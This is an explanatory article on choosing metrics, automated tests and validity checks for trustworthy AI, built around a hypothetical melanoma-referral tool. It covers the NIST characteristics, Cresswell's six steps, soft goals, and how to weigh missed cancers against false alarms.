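# Choosing metrics and automated tests for trustworthy AI, and handling goals that cannot be measured well

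## What trustworthy-AI measurement involves

Trustworthy AI refers to a set of aims that an AI system should meet besides doing its main task well. These usually include fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and human control. Measuring trustworthiness means finding out how far a particular system meets each aim. A team can check some aims by comparing a number with a required threshold, but people have to judge the others by looking at the evidence.

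*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) concentrates on five aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness and privacy. A fair system treats different populations equally or equitably, and one way to check this is to measure the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups, such as age bands. Privacy concerns what outsiders can learn about the people whose data trained the system. For example, an attacker might try to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy because a stronger one might succeed. Researchers therefore prefer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record can change the results only slightly.

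A robust system keeps working under varied conditions, including when an attacker has made changes to the input that are too small for a person to notice. Explainability lets people see why the system reached a decision, often through a score for how much each feature of the input contributed. The fifth aspect, uncertainty quantification, involves estimating how uncertain each output is. Conformal prediction, for instance, returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and a larger set indicates greater uncertainty.

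Cresswell intended these five as a selection, and also briefly mentions safety, alignment with human values, diversity, reproducibility, accountability and human agency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the field differently, listing seven characteristics in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

| NIST characteristic | Meaning in brief | Nearest of Cresswell's five |
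|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the needs of its intended use, and it goes on doing so over time | Robustness, in part |
| Safe | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | None |
| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them | Robustness, and privacy in part |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which accountability requires | None |
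| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means for its purpose | Explainability |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system helps to safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The makers address harmful bias and discrimination | Fairness |

Uncertainty quantification has no row of its own here. NIST counts accuracy towards validity, the base on which the other characteristics rest, while Cresswell treats it as usefulness, which is separate from the five aspects and may conflict with them. A third list, from an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019, has seven principles, including human agency and oversight, and societal and environmental well-being. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack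 and Bendechache, 2024) uses these principles to sort 63 publications. It finds an established range of metrics for fairness but offers only starting points for the other six principles.

No list is final, and a team that adopts one in full also adopts its gaps. The NIST list is under revision. It is part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the guide's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's online catalogue of metrics and measurement methods already uses slightly different labels, with "Fair" and "Accurate & Bias-Managed" as separate tags.

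### An example: sorting photographs of skin lesions

A hypothetical tool helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients to a skin specialist. The doctor photographs a mark on a patient's skin, and the tool classifies the photograph as "refer" or "do not refer". The doctor sees the result and makes the decision. Practices use the tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

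The tool can make two kinds of mistake, and one does more harm than the other. If it misses a melanoma, the patient may go without treatment. If it raises a false alarm, the patient has an anxious wait and an unnecessary examination, and other patients can be harmed too. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) contains a case study of a similar tool for British general practices, which have too few dermatologists to refer to, so needless referrals delay the treatment of serious cases. The developers trained their model on 30,000 cases diagnosed by 25 dermatologists and wanted it to perform equally well across ethnic groups. They then decided to compare skin types, which track skin tone, instead of ethnic groups. They were still assessing fairness, but changing the groups changed what they had to measure.

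The people who build, buy and use the hypothetical tool, and the patients it sorts, have at least these goals for it:

- It catches melanomas.
- It sends few patients with harmless marks to a specialist.
- It works as well on dark skin as on light skin.
- Nobody can use it to learn whose photographs and records went into its training.
- It copes with poor lighting, blurred pictures and new cameras.
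- It shows the doctor which parts of the picture led to the result.
- It signals when it is unsure.
- The doctor stays in real control of the referral and feels free to overrule the tool.
- Patients are able to understand a referral, and to question it.

The law may add to what has to be measured. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) say that a melanoma detector would probably count as high-risk. The Act gives no figure, and they found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that clarified what "appropriate" means. Makers have to choose their own metrics and justify them in the technical documentation.

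### The basic terms

A *metric* is a rule that turns observations of a system into a number. One metric for the skin tool is the share of patients with melanoma whom it marks for referral. A *pass mark* is the value that a metric must reach, with a stated confidence, for people to accept the system. The team might require the test to show, with 95% confidence, that the tool refers at least nine in ten patients with melanoma. The confidence requirement is needed because a poor tool can do well by luck when tested on only a few patients.

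Choosing metrics and setting their thresholds both involve judgements about harm. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin cancer app whose makers claimed "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reported it could score about as high. NIST's framework recommends human judgement in choosing both the metrics and their exact thresholds.

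An *automated test* is a check that runs without anyone deciding each time whether to run it, and that compares its result with a pass mark. For example, each time a developer changes the skin tool, a server could run the new version on a fixed set of photographs and block the change if the tool now misses too many melanomas. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future testing standard defines testing as one of many evaluation methods, in which evaluators determine a measurable characteristic by a specified and repeatable procedure. Evaluation may also be qualitative, so it can include interviews with patients.

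The definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification are still unsettled. NIST was still asking for comments on how to define them in August 2026, when it published a draft called *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. In its earlier call for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it had described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Two teams that both report they "tested for fairness" may therefore have done quite different things.

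A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of the thing they care about. For example, the share of patients who tick "I understood the explanation" on a form is a proxy for the share who understood it. A proxy's usefulness depends on its *validity*, the degree to which it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Some patients will tick the box out of politeness, which makes this proxy less valid.

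A *constraint* is a limit that the system must respect even when breaking it would improve results elsewhere. It can be exact, such as a rule that no photograph may leave the practice's computers. It can also be soft, such as a rule that the doctor must keep real control of the decision. People may reasonably disagree about whether a busy doctor who accepts nearly every result has kept that control.

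A *soft goal* has no clear-cut criterion for success, and people judge it by whether the evidence that it has been met is good enough. One example is that patients can understand and question a referral. Cresswell uses this category, and NIST likewise accepts that evaluators cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria. Whether a goal is soft can also depend on how evaluators choose to assess it. In NIST's example, they could break user satisfaction down into detailed metrics for automated testing, or leave it abstract and survey users. NIST's catalogue includes numerical metrics as well as focus groups and interviews, which it tags as relevant to every characteristic of trustworthiness.

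### Cresswell's six steps

Cresswell's main argument is that work on one aspect often damages another, and the paper describes documented harms for every pair of the five aspects. Protecting privacy, for example, can reduce fairness. The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is to cap how far any single training example can shift the model, and then add random noise. Examples from groups that are rare in the data or harder to classify tend to need the largest shifts, so the cap limits them most, and the model ends up less accurate for those groups than for others. If few of the skin tool's training photographs showed dark skin, protecting patients' privacy could make the tool worse for patients with dark skin, and a team that checked only privacy and overall accuracy might not notice.

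Cresswell's advice to practitioners, meaning the people who build and deploy such systems now, follows from this argument. It has six steps:

1. Before development, list the relevant aspects and rank them by importance, together with developers, users and the people whom the system will affect.
2. Set clear metrics and build automated tests for each aspect where possible, and recognise the goals and constraints that are soft.
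3. Before applying a technical fix or optimising for a metric, work out how the aspects could help or harm one another.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harmful interaction is, and give most attention to the worst.
5. When a fix is meant to improve one aspect, run the system with and without it, and measure the effect on every other aspect as well as on accuracy.
6. Where aspects conflict, compromise according to the ranking from the first step.

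The later steps depend heavily on the second, because without metrics a team has nothing to compare in the fifth step and much less information when it bargains in the sixth. Yet Cresswell gives the second step only four sentences and cites no study in them. The paper's other evidence, which is about interactions, gives a team good reason to check every aspect, but it does not show that choosing metrics early or automating the checks has the effects Cresswell expects. Cresswell makes three claims about the second step, and each needs testing.

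The claim that choosing metrics before development "will clarify these goals from the outset" is plausible. A team choosing a metric for the skin tool may argue about how many false alarms are worth one caught melanoma, which would clarify the goal. But a team can also choose plain accuracy out of habit, thereby treating false alarms and missed melanomas as equally bad without discussing it.

Cresswell writes, "Automated testing removes selection bias which helps ensure negative effects are caught." *Selection bias* here means the distortion that arises when what people check or report depends on what they expect or hope to find. Developers who have just improved the skin tool's privacy protection may see no reason to re-examine its results on dark skin, but an automated test of those results would run after every change regardless. This is a good reason to expect less bias, but not to expect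 none, because people still decide which tests to write and which photographs to put in them.

Cresswell also acknowledges that metrics will not cover everything. It asks for metrics and tests only "when possible", and tells practitioners to recognise "soft goals and constraints within the deployment context" (the users, affected people, setting, laws and purpose of the particular system). The paper does not define a soft goal or explain what a team should do after recognising one, and the wording leaves open whether the constraints are soft as well. The four later steps do not mention soft goals, and the aids Cresswell offers for settling conflicts are the ranking, estimates of risk and "quantitative metrics". A team could therefore rank patients' ability to question a referral highly in the first step, but have no figure for it to compare with the tool's count of missed cancers when bargaining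 over conflicts in the sixth.

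## Deciding which goals can be measured

The first of Cresswell's six steps produces a ranked list of words such as "fairness" and "privacy". Before a team can test for any of these, it has to decide what the word means for its own system and which observations would count as evidence for or against it. The team can then ask whether any number would be enough to determine if the system meets the goal.

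### Listing and ranking the goals

For the skin-lesion tool, the group drawing up the list should include developers, family doctors, the dermatologists who receive the referrals, and patients. Some of the patients should have dark skin, and some should have had a late diagnosis or a needless referral. It may help to ask each person what would make them stop trusting the tool, because failures are often easier for people to describe than ideals, and easier for a team to observe.

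The group should keep constraints out of the ranking. If no photograph may leave the practice's computers, ranking that rule fourth would wrongly suggest that the team could trade it for the goal ranked third.

Ranking the goals before defining them is also risky. A dermatologist and a patient might both put fairness first, but the dermatologist might mean that urgent cases are seen soonest, while the patient means that dark skin does not lower the chance of detection. The group should therefore roughly define the goals before ranking them, then revisit the ranking once the definitions are firm. It should also record who ranked what. If every patient with dark skin puts equal performance first and everyone else puts it fifth, an average would hide the disagreement.

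Even a good ranking shows only the order of importance. A team can use it to see that missed melanomas matter more than needless referrals, but not to work out how many needless referrals are worth accepting to catch one melanoma.

### From a word to a number

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI should borrow their methods. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

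- The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word.
- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition. It specifies which observable facts count and how they combine.
- The *measurement instrument* is the set of procedures and materials that produces the numbers, such as instructions for annotators, software and scoring rules.
- The *measurements* are the numbers themselves.

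Wallach and colleagues had generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in mind, but they note that the framework also suits other machine-learning systems. "Fair referral" can serve as an example.

The background concept of fairness is broad. People might call referrals fair if patients with equal need are equally likely to be referred, if every group gets the same share of appointments, or if "refer" means the same risk whoever the patient is. They might also care about waiting times or whether the doctor listened.

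To systematise the concept, the group has to choose a definition. It might decide that, among adults who have a melanoma when the doctor takes the photograph, the tool should refer the same share in every skin-tone group. To measure this, the team needs each patient's skin-tone group, whether the patient had melanoma, and the tool's result. The team works out the share of melanoma patients referred in each group and subtracts the lowest from the highest. The definition leaves out waiting times and needless referrals, and a patient can see that and object without reading any code. Wallach and colleagues consider this a main benefit of writing the definition separately from the scoring script, which few people outside machine learning can challenge.

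The instrument has to supply the three facts. Two trained nurses could match each patient's skin to a printed chart, with a third nurse settling disagreements. If a surgeon had removed the mark, a laboratory report would show whether it was melanoma. For the other patients, the team could search a cancer register a year later. Each of these choices can introduce error. Skin looks darker in a dim room, and some melanomas will still be undiagnosed after a year.

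The measurements also depend on whose data the team uses. The 10,000 patients in the example would have only about 100 melanomas, probably very few of them on dark skin, so the team might turn to hospital archives. Suppose the tool refers 276 of the 300 melanomas found there on light skin (92%) and 48 of the 60 on dark skin (80%), a gap of 12 percentage points. But hospital archives hold only the cancers that somebody eventually recognised. If doctors tend to overlook one form of melanoma on dark skin, that form will be scarce in the test too, and the true gap may be larger.

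People working on the instrument often have to revisit the definition. If the skin-tone chart has ten shades and only three patients match the darkest, the team will want to merge shades. Merging them changes what "every skin-tone group" means, so the team should tell the people who agreed to the definition.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. They point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models stereotype people. The makers of both tests defined stereotypes only broadly and left crowdworkers to decide whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

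### Checking that the number means what it should

A measurement should be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives much the same result if nothing has changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes an unreliable measure of income in the UK's Universal Credit benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a month that began on the date they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. A different application date would have given a different income for the same job.

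A reliable instrument can still give the same wrong result every time, so Jacobs and Wallach also set out seven kinds of validity. Checking each one can reveal different problems.

A measure has *face validity* if its results look plausible. Many US school districts have rated teachers with statistical models based on changes in their students' test scores. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Implausible results like these are a good reason to reject a measure, but plausible results are only weak evidence that the measure is valid, as *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out.

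*Content validity* means that a measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. This measure leaves out crimes that led to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

*Convergent validity* means agreement with other validated measures of the same thing. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher, got a low score from a model despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents. Agreement can also mislead, as COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools that count arrests because they share its flaw.

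*Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not pick up something else. Researchers have had trouble showing this for tests of social intelligence, because the scores closely follow scores for mental alertness. AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' text, have a similar problem. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) report in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that these judges often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

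A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts related facts that were not used to calculate it. Some US health programmes offer extra care to the patients who need it most, and many pick those patients by predicting the future cost of their care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. Cost depends on access to care as well as on need. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

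A measure has *hypothesis validity* if its results support what people already have good reason to believe about the concept. For example, studies have shown that people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health. If a researcher measures status by income alone, students from wealthy families will look like an exception, because they have low incomes but good health. Jacobs and Wallach admit that hypothesis validity is not always clearly distinct from predictive validity.

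*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. Districts used the teacher scores to help decide whom to keep, and teachers responded by teaching to the test. Scores can also become standards. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test that uses an automated scorer called Perspective API to detect hateful and toxic text. The test has become an accepted standard despite the scorer's known biases and limitations.

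The 12-point gap for the skin tool needs the same scrutiny. If practices with more dark-skinned patients have older cameras, the cameras may account for part of the gap, which would be a failure of discriminant validity. The team could check this by comparing patients photographed with the same model of camera. It could also check whether melanomas in the group with the lower share are later diagnosed at a more advanced stage. If they are not, the team would need to re-examine either the gap or its understanding of the gap's effects.

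### How often researchers skip the definition

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmarks for large language models. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. A language model, first tested on 50 articles that people had also labelled, cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose 445 to read in depth.

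Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, which leaves only about 41% of the articles with a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of validity, and merely suggesting that their design better captured users' intentions was enough to count. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

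These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read 46 of the articles agreed only moderately. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review covers published research on language models, not the private tests that companies run on medical tools. Still, the researchers who wrote these articles were presenting new measures to experts and had good reason to define their terms, so it seems unlikely that busy product teams do much better.

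People skip the definition partly because writing one takes a lot of work. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help. They produced structured definitions of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, in three ways. First, they gave a language model a single prompt. Second, they had several AI agents search the literature, discuss the concept while playing experts, and then draft and criticise a definition. Third, for comparison, they converted definitions from existing academic papers into the same format.

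A human expert on each concept then spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 to 5, with 5 the best:

| Concept and quality scored | Single prompt | Several agents | Existing paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: ease of turning it into a measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
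| Digital empathy: ease of turning it into a measurement | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: fineness of distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The AI drafts mostly did as well as the converted papers or better, but the comparison was unfair because the papers were not written for this format. The main fault in the AI drafts was inconsistency. One definition of a "target group" named several protected characteristics that its list of options omitted, while migration status appeared only in the list. Another draft defined race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". Using several agents did not reliably improve the definition. It left a record of sources and discussion that reviewers could check, but the experts gave that record only 3 and 2 out of 5 for how well they could trace its decisions and sources.

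This is a small trial. Each concept had a single rater, both raters were co-authors, and the model was OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the definitions led to better measurements, and they warn that simulated experts cannot replace real ones or the communities affected. For the skin tool, a model could usefully list possible meanings of "fair referral" before the meeting, so that patients and doctors have something to correct.

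### The four stages of NIST's draft framework

NIST's draft framework for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), called TEVV-Athlon, offers a way to organise this work. An organisation uses it to design its own assessment, also called a TEVV-Athlon, instead of applying a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Evaluators put an AI system through a set of "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure.

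Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". NIST illustrates them by constructing an example TEVV-Athlon. For the skin tool, the stages might run like this:

1. The practices state what they need to know, such as whether the tool finds melanomas on all skin tones and whether doctors still make the decisions.
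2. They define those concepts and design ways to study them. They might plan a test on archived photographs, a session in which doctors use the tool without knowing that some of its results are wrong, and interviews with patients.
3. They carry out the plan and collect the data.
4. They interpret the results together and ask what remains unknown. The tool might do well on light skin while the evidence on dark skin is too thin to support a conclusion.

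Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, approves of the last stage because managers tend to treat a pass as proof that a risk is gone. The draft also contains a warning about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target.

The stages fit well with the four levels of Wallach and colleagues, except that NIST starts from the organisation's objectives. A practice's objectives may not include everything its patients care about, so a team that uses the framework should involve patients in the first stage. By the time the practices interpret the results, it will be too late for patients to add a goal.

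### Why some goals resist measurement

Careful definition helps with every goal, but some goals are still hard to measure. This difficulty has at least five causes, and several can apply to the same goal.

Some goals are hard to measure because people disagree about what they mean. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of it. Their best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that such a system cannot be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates.

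The same conflict arises with the skin tool. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 patients with light skin have melanoma but only 1 in 1,000 with dark skin, and that in both groups the tool catches 90% of melanomas and raises false alarms for 10% of the other patients. The error rates are equal, but about 1 in 12 referred patients with light skin would have melanoma, compared with about 1 in 112 with dark skin. Whether this is fair depends on values, and Jacobs and Wallach object to settling such questions within the mathematics, where the people affected cannot easily take part.

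Another cause is dependence on context. A doctor with twenty minutes per patient may stay in control of a tool, while a doctor with five minutes may simply follow its output. Wallach and colleagues say that people must recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, so a vendor's figure from one clinic may mean little in another.

Some effects appear too late to inform the decision. If doctors slowly lose the skill of recognising melanoma because they rely on the tool, the loss may take years to show, but the practices have to decide on the tool now. NIST similarly notes in its outline for a testing standard that some characteristics are testable in theory but not feasible to address in practice.

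Other goals, such as giving a good explanation, have no agreed right answer to compare with, whereas a laboratory can usually determine whether a mark was melanoma. People often use human ratings as the standard, but those have problems too. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that used AI judges to grade the fluency of the same set of news summaries. One gave its judge no definition of fluency, and another used a new one. The third used the original definition but mixed it up with disfluency, a speech disorder.

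Finally, some values have no common scale. A team might measure both melanomas caught and patients' sense of being respected, but have no way to convert one into the other. This undermines any single score for "trustworthiness". In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) criticises a chart from the AI company Anthropic that combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy figure, and argues that evaluators should report the spread of results instead of a single verdict. That makes disagreement visible, but people still have to decide what to do about it.

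### The dispute over whether every quality can have a scale

Software engineers have argued about such goals for decades. *Representing and Using Nonfunctional Requirements* (John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon, 1992) treats qualities such as accuracy and performance as goals that designers can break into smaller goals and link to design choices, recording whether each choice helps or harms the goal. The term "soft goal" comes from later work in this tradition, which called such goals "softgoals".

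Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon described these goals as "satisficed" rather than satisfied. They took the word from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who had used it in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. They changed its meaning somewhat. In Simon's sense, a person can satisfice using an exact threshold, as when a house seller takes the first offer above a set price. A softgoal has no such threshold, and designers treat it as satisficed when there is enough evidence for it and little against it.

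The best argument for softgoals is that designers often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, and the direction can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the skin tool could book the specialist's appointment automatically. The patient would then find out about the referral after the booking, which would make the referral harder to question. The team can see this and reject the feature without measuring anything. If the team had needed a figure first, it might have counted something easy, such as the number of leaflets handed out, and concluded that there was no problem.

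Tom Gilb, an engineer and consultant, argues that people can put every quality they care about on a scale. In *Principles of Software Engineering Management* (1988) and later books, he asks engineers to name the scale, the way to measure it and the level they want, and to split a complicated quality into several scales. Suzanne and James Robertson similarly want every requirement to have a "fit criterion", a measure that lets a tester decide whether a product meets the requirement, in *Mastering the Requirements Process* (first published in 1999). For the skin tool, a fit criterion might be that at least 80 of 100 referred patients, phoned within a week, can explain why the doctor referred them and how to ask for a second opinion.

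This position is strong because vague words let people believe they agree when they do not. Looking for a scale exposes the disagreement early, while it is still easy to fix. Even a rough number is better than none, as long as everyone remembers it is rough. If nobody can describe an observation that would distinguish a tool that leaves the doctor in control from one that does not, the developers have nothing to aim at and a vendor can claim success whatever happens.

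The two positions are more similar than they seem. People who use softgoals can attach numbers to parts of a goal, and Gilb expects engineers to revise their scales as they learn. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a system that reaches the agreed number has met the goal. For the Robertsons, a product that meets the fit criterion has met the requirement. In the softgoal tradition, reaching the number is one piece of evidence, and people may reasonably conclude that the goal is still unmet.

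Suppose that 85 of the 100 patients give good answers on the phone, but several add that they would never dare to question their doctor. Gilb could reply that the team should add a scale for fear, which would probably help. But the team noticed the problem only by comparing its scale with what it had meant by "able to question a referral". It will have to compare the new scale with its intent too, and that takes judgment rather than another scale. The school district that scored Sarah Wysocki had a scale and a procedure for measuring it, and her score still conflicted with what the people around her could see.

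Gilb and the Robertsons seem right that a team should look for a scale for every goal, but some scales may not be valid enough to be the only basis for judging whether a goal has been met.

### Sorting the goals

A team can sort its goals by asking up to three questions about each one:

1. Do developers, users and the people affected agree on a definition that specifies which observations would show success? If they do not, the goal is soft.
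2. Can the team make those observations before the decision that depends on them, and would competent judges agree about what they saw? If so, the goal is measurable.
3. If not, is there a substitute quantity, with evidence from a similar setting that it follows the real thing closely enough to base the decision on? If so, the goal is measurable by proxy. Otherwise it is soft.

The third question has no exact cut-off. Wallach and colleagues concede that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, and say only that higher stakes call for a higher standard. For a medical tool, it is probably safer to treat doubtful cases as soft. This takes some of reviewers' time, but relying on a bad proxy can lead to a harmful tool being approved because it scored well. A team could also call a goal soft to avoid an embarrassing number, so it should write down which scales it considered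 and why it rejected them.

Many goals are easier to sort after splitting them. For the skin tool, the result might look like this:

| Goal | Sorting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Catches melanomas | Measurable | Archived cases have laboratory results or later diagnoses |
| Sends few patients with harmless marks to a specialist | Measurable | The same records show which marks were harmless |
| Works as well on dark skin as on light | Measurable, after a choice | People must first agree which kind of equality they want |
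| Nobody can learn whose records went into training | By proxy | The team can try known attacks, but not future ones |
| Copes with poor lighting, blur and new cameras | Measurable for lighting, blur and existing cameras; by proxy for future ones | Nobody can test a camera that does not exist yet |
| Shows which parts of the picture led to the result | By proxy | The team can hide the highlighted parts and see whether the result changes |
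| Signals when it is unsure | Measurable | The team can compare the signals with actual mistakes |
| Doctor stays in real control | Soft | People disagree about what control requires, and some effects take years |
| Patients can understand a referral and question it | By proxy for understanding; soft for questioning | Patients can explain the referral in their own words, but silence may mean agreement or fear |

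The sorting holds only for one deployment context. If a hospital wanted specialists to use the tool, or a company wanted to sell it to patients as a phone app, the team would have to go through the questions again. With the app, no doctor would be in control, and "refer" would become advice to somebody alone at home.

Numbers can still be useful for a soft goal. The practices should count how often doctors overrule the tool, which is easy to do. But if doctors accept 97% of its results, the tool could be nearly always right, or the doctors could have stopped checking. The session with deliberately wrong results would help show which, because a doctor who is still checking should catch some of them. People would still have to decide how many a doctor must catch to count as being in control, and whether catching them in a test shows much about how well doctors check results on a busy Monday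 morning.

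## Choosing a metric for each aspect

Once a team has sorted its goals, it needs a metric for each measurable one. Accuracy is a poor metric for catching melanomas, even though this looks like the easiest goal on the skin-lesion list and accuracy is the metric most people would think of first. Only 100 of the 10,000 patients have melanoma, so a program that always answered "do not refer" would be 99% accurate but miss every melanoma.

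### The four outcomes

Suppose that the real tool refers 95 of the 100 patients with melanoma, and correctly passes over 80% of the patients without it. Its results fall into four groups:

| | "Refer" | "Do not refer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
| No melanoma | 1,980 (false positives) | 7,920 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,075 | 7,925 | 10,000 |

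Four common metrics come straight from this table:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all results that are right: (95 + 7,920) / 10,000, or about 80%.
- *Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of patients with melanoma whom the tool refers: 95 / 100, or 95%.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without melanoma whom the tool does not refer: 7,920 / 9,900, or 80%.
- *Precision*, also known as positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of referred patients who have melanoma: 95 / 2,075, or 4.6%.

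Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that each metric reflects a view of which errors matter. Recall leaves out false alarms, so a tool that referred everybody would score 100%. Precision leaves out missed cancers, so a tool that correctly referred one patient and nobody else would also score 100%. Accuracy counts both errors equally.

Precision also depends on how common the disease is. If a hospital clinic used the same tool on patients of whom 20% had melanoma, and recall and specificity stayed the same, precision would rise from 4.6% to 54%. A vendor could truthfully quote the hospital figure to a family practice, where precision would be far lower. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye medicine, asks researchers to report predictive values at the prevalence expected in the intended setting. Precision is still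 useful because it is the probability that a referred patient has cancer, which is what the patient wants to know.

### Weighing one error against another

Suppose the developers also have a stricter version of the tool, which refers only the most suspicious marks. It misses 40 melanomas but raises just 99 false alarms.

| | Always "do not refer" | Current tool | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
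| Missed melanomas | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1,980 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| Recall | 0% | 95% | 60% |
| Specificity | 100% | 80% | 99% |
| Precision | Undefined | 4.6% | 37.7% |

To choose between the two versions, the team has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a factor, U. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed melanoma as U, the total harm is 5U + 1,980 for the current tool and 40U + 99 for the stricter version. These totals are equal when U is about 54, so a team that thinks one missed melanoma is worse than 54 false alarms should prefer the current tool.

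The team does not have to agree on an exact value for U, because a dermatologist who puts it at 100 and a patient who puts it at 1,000 would choose the same version. The current tool also has to do less harm than two options that need no AI. Referring nobody does less harm than the tool if U is below about 21, and referring everybody does less harm than the tool if U is above 1,584.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that using U at all is controversial because it assumes that people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. Some ethicists reject that assumption. The objection is serious, but a team that leaves U out still has to make the trade-off. If it picks the current tool over the stricter version, it accepts 1,881 extra false alarms to catch 35 more melanomas.

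*Expected cost* turns this weighing into a metric. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) defines it as the average cost per test case, using a table that gives a cost for each combination of true answer and decision. For the skin tool, where p is the share of patients with melanoma, the formula is:

expected cost = p × (1 − recall) × U + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

With U at 99, the expected cost is 0.25 per patient for the current tool and 0.41 for the stricter version. The team can set p to the value for the place where doctors will use the tool, even if the test photographs contain far more melanomas. Speech researchers have used expected cost widely, including in evaluations run by NIST. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks.

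Many tools first estimate a probability of disease and then compare it with a decision threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains how the threshold follows from the harms. Referral is worthwhile when the probability of melanoma is above 1 / (1 + U), so a U of 99 gives a threshold of 1%. The paper's own example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians consulted from different countries considered thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two) reasonable.

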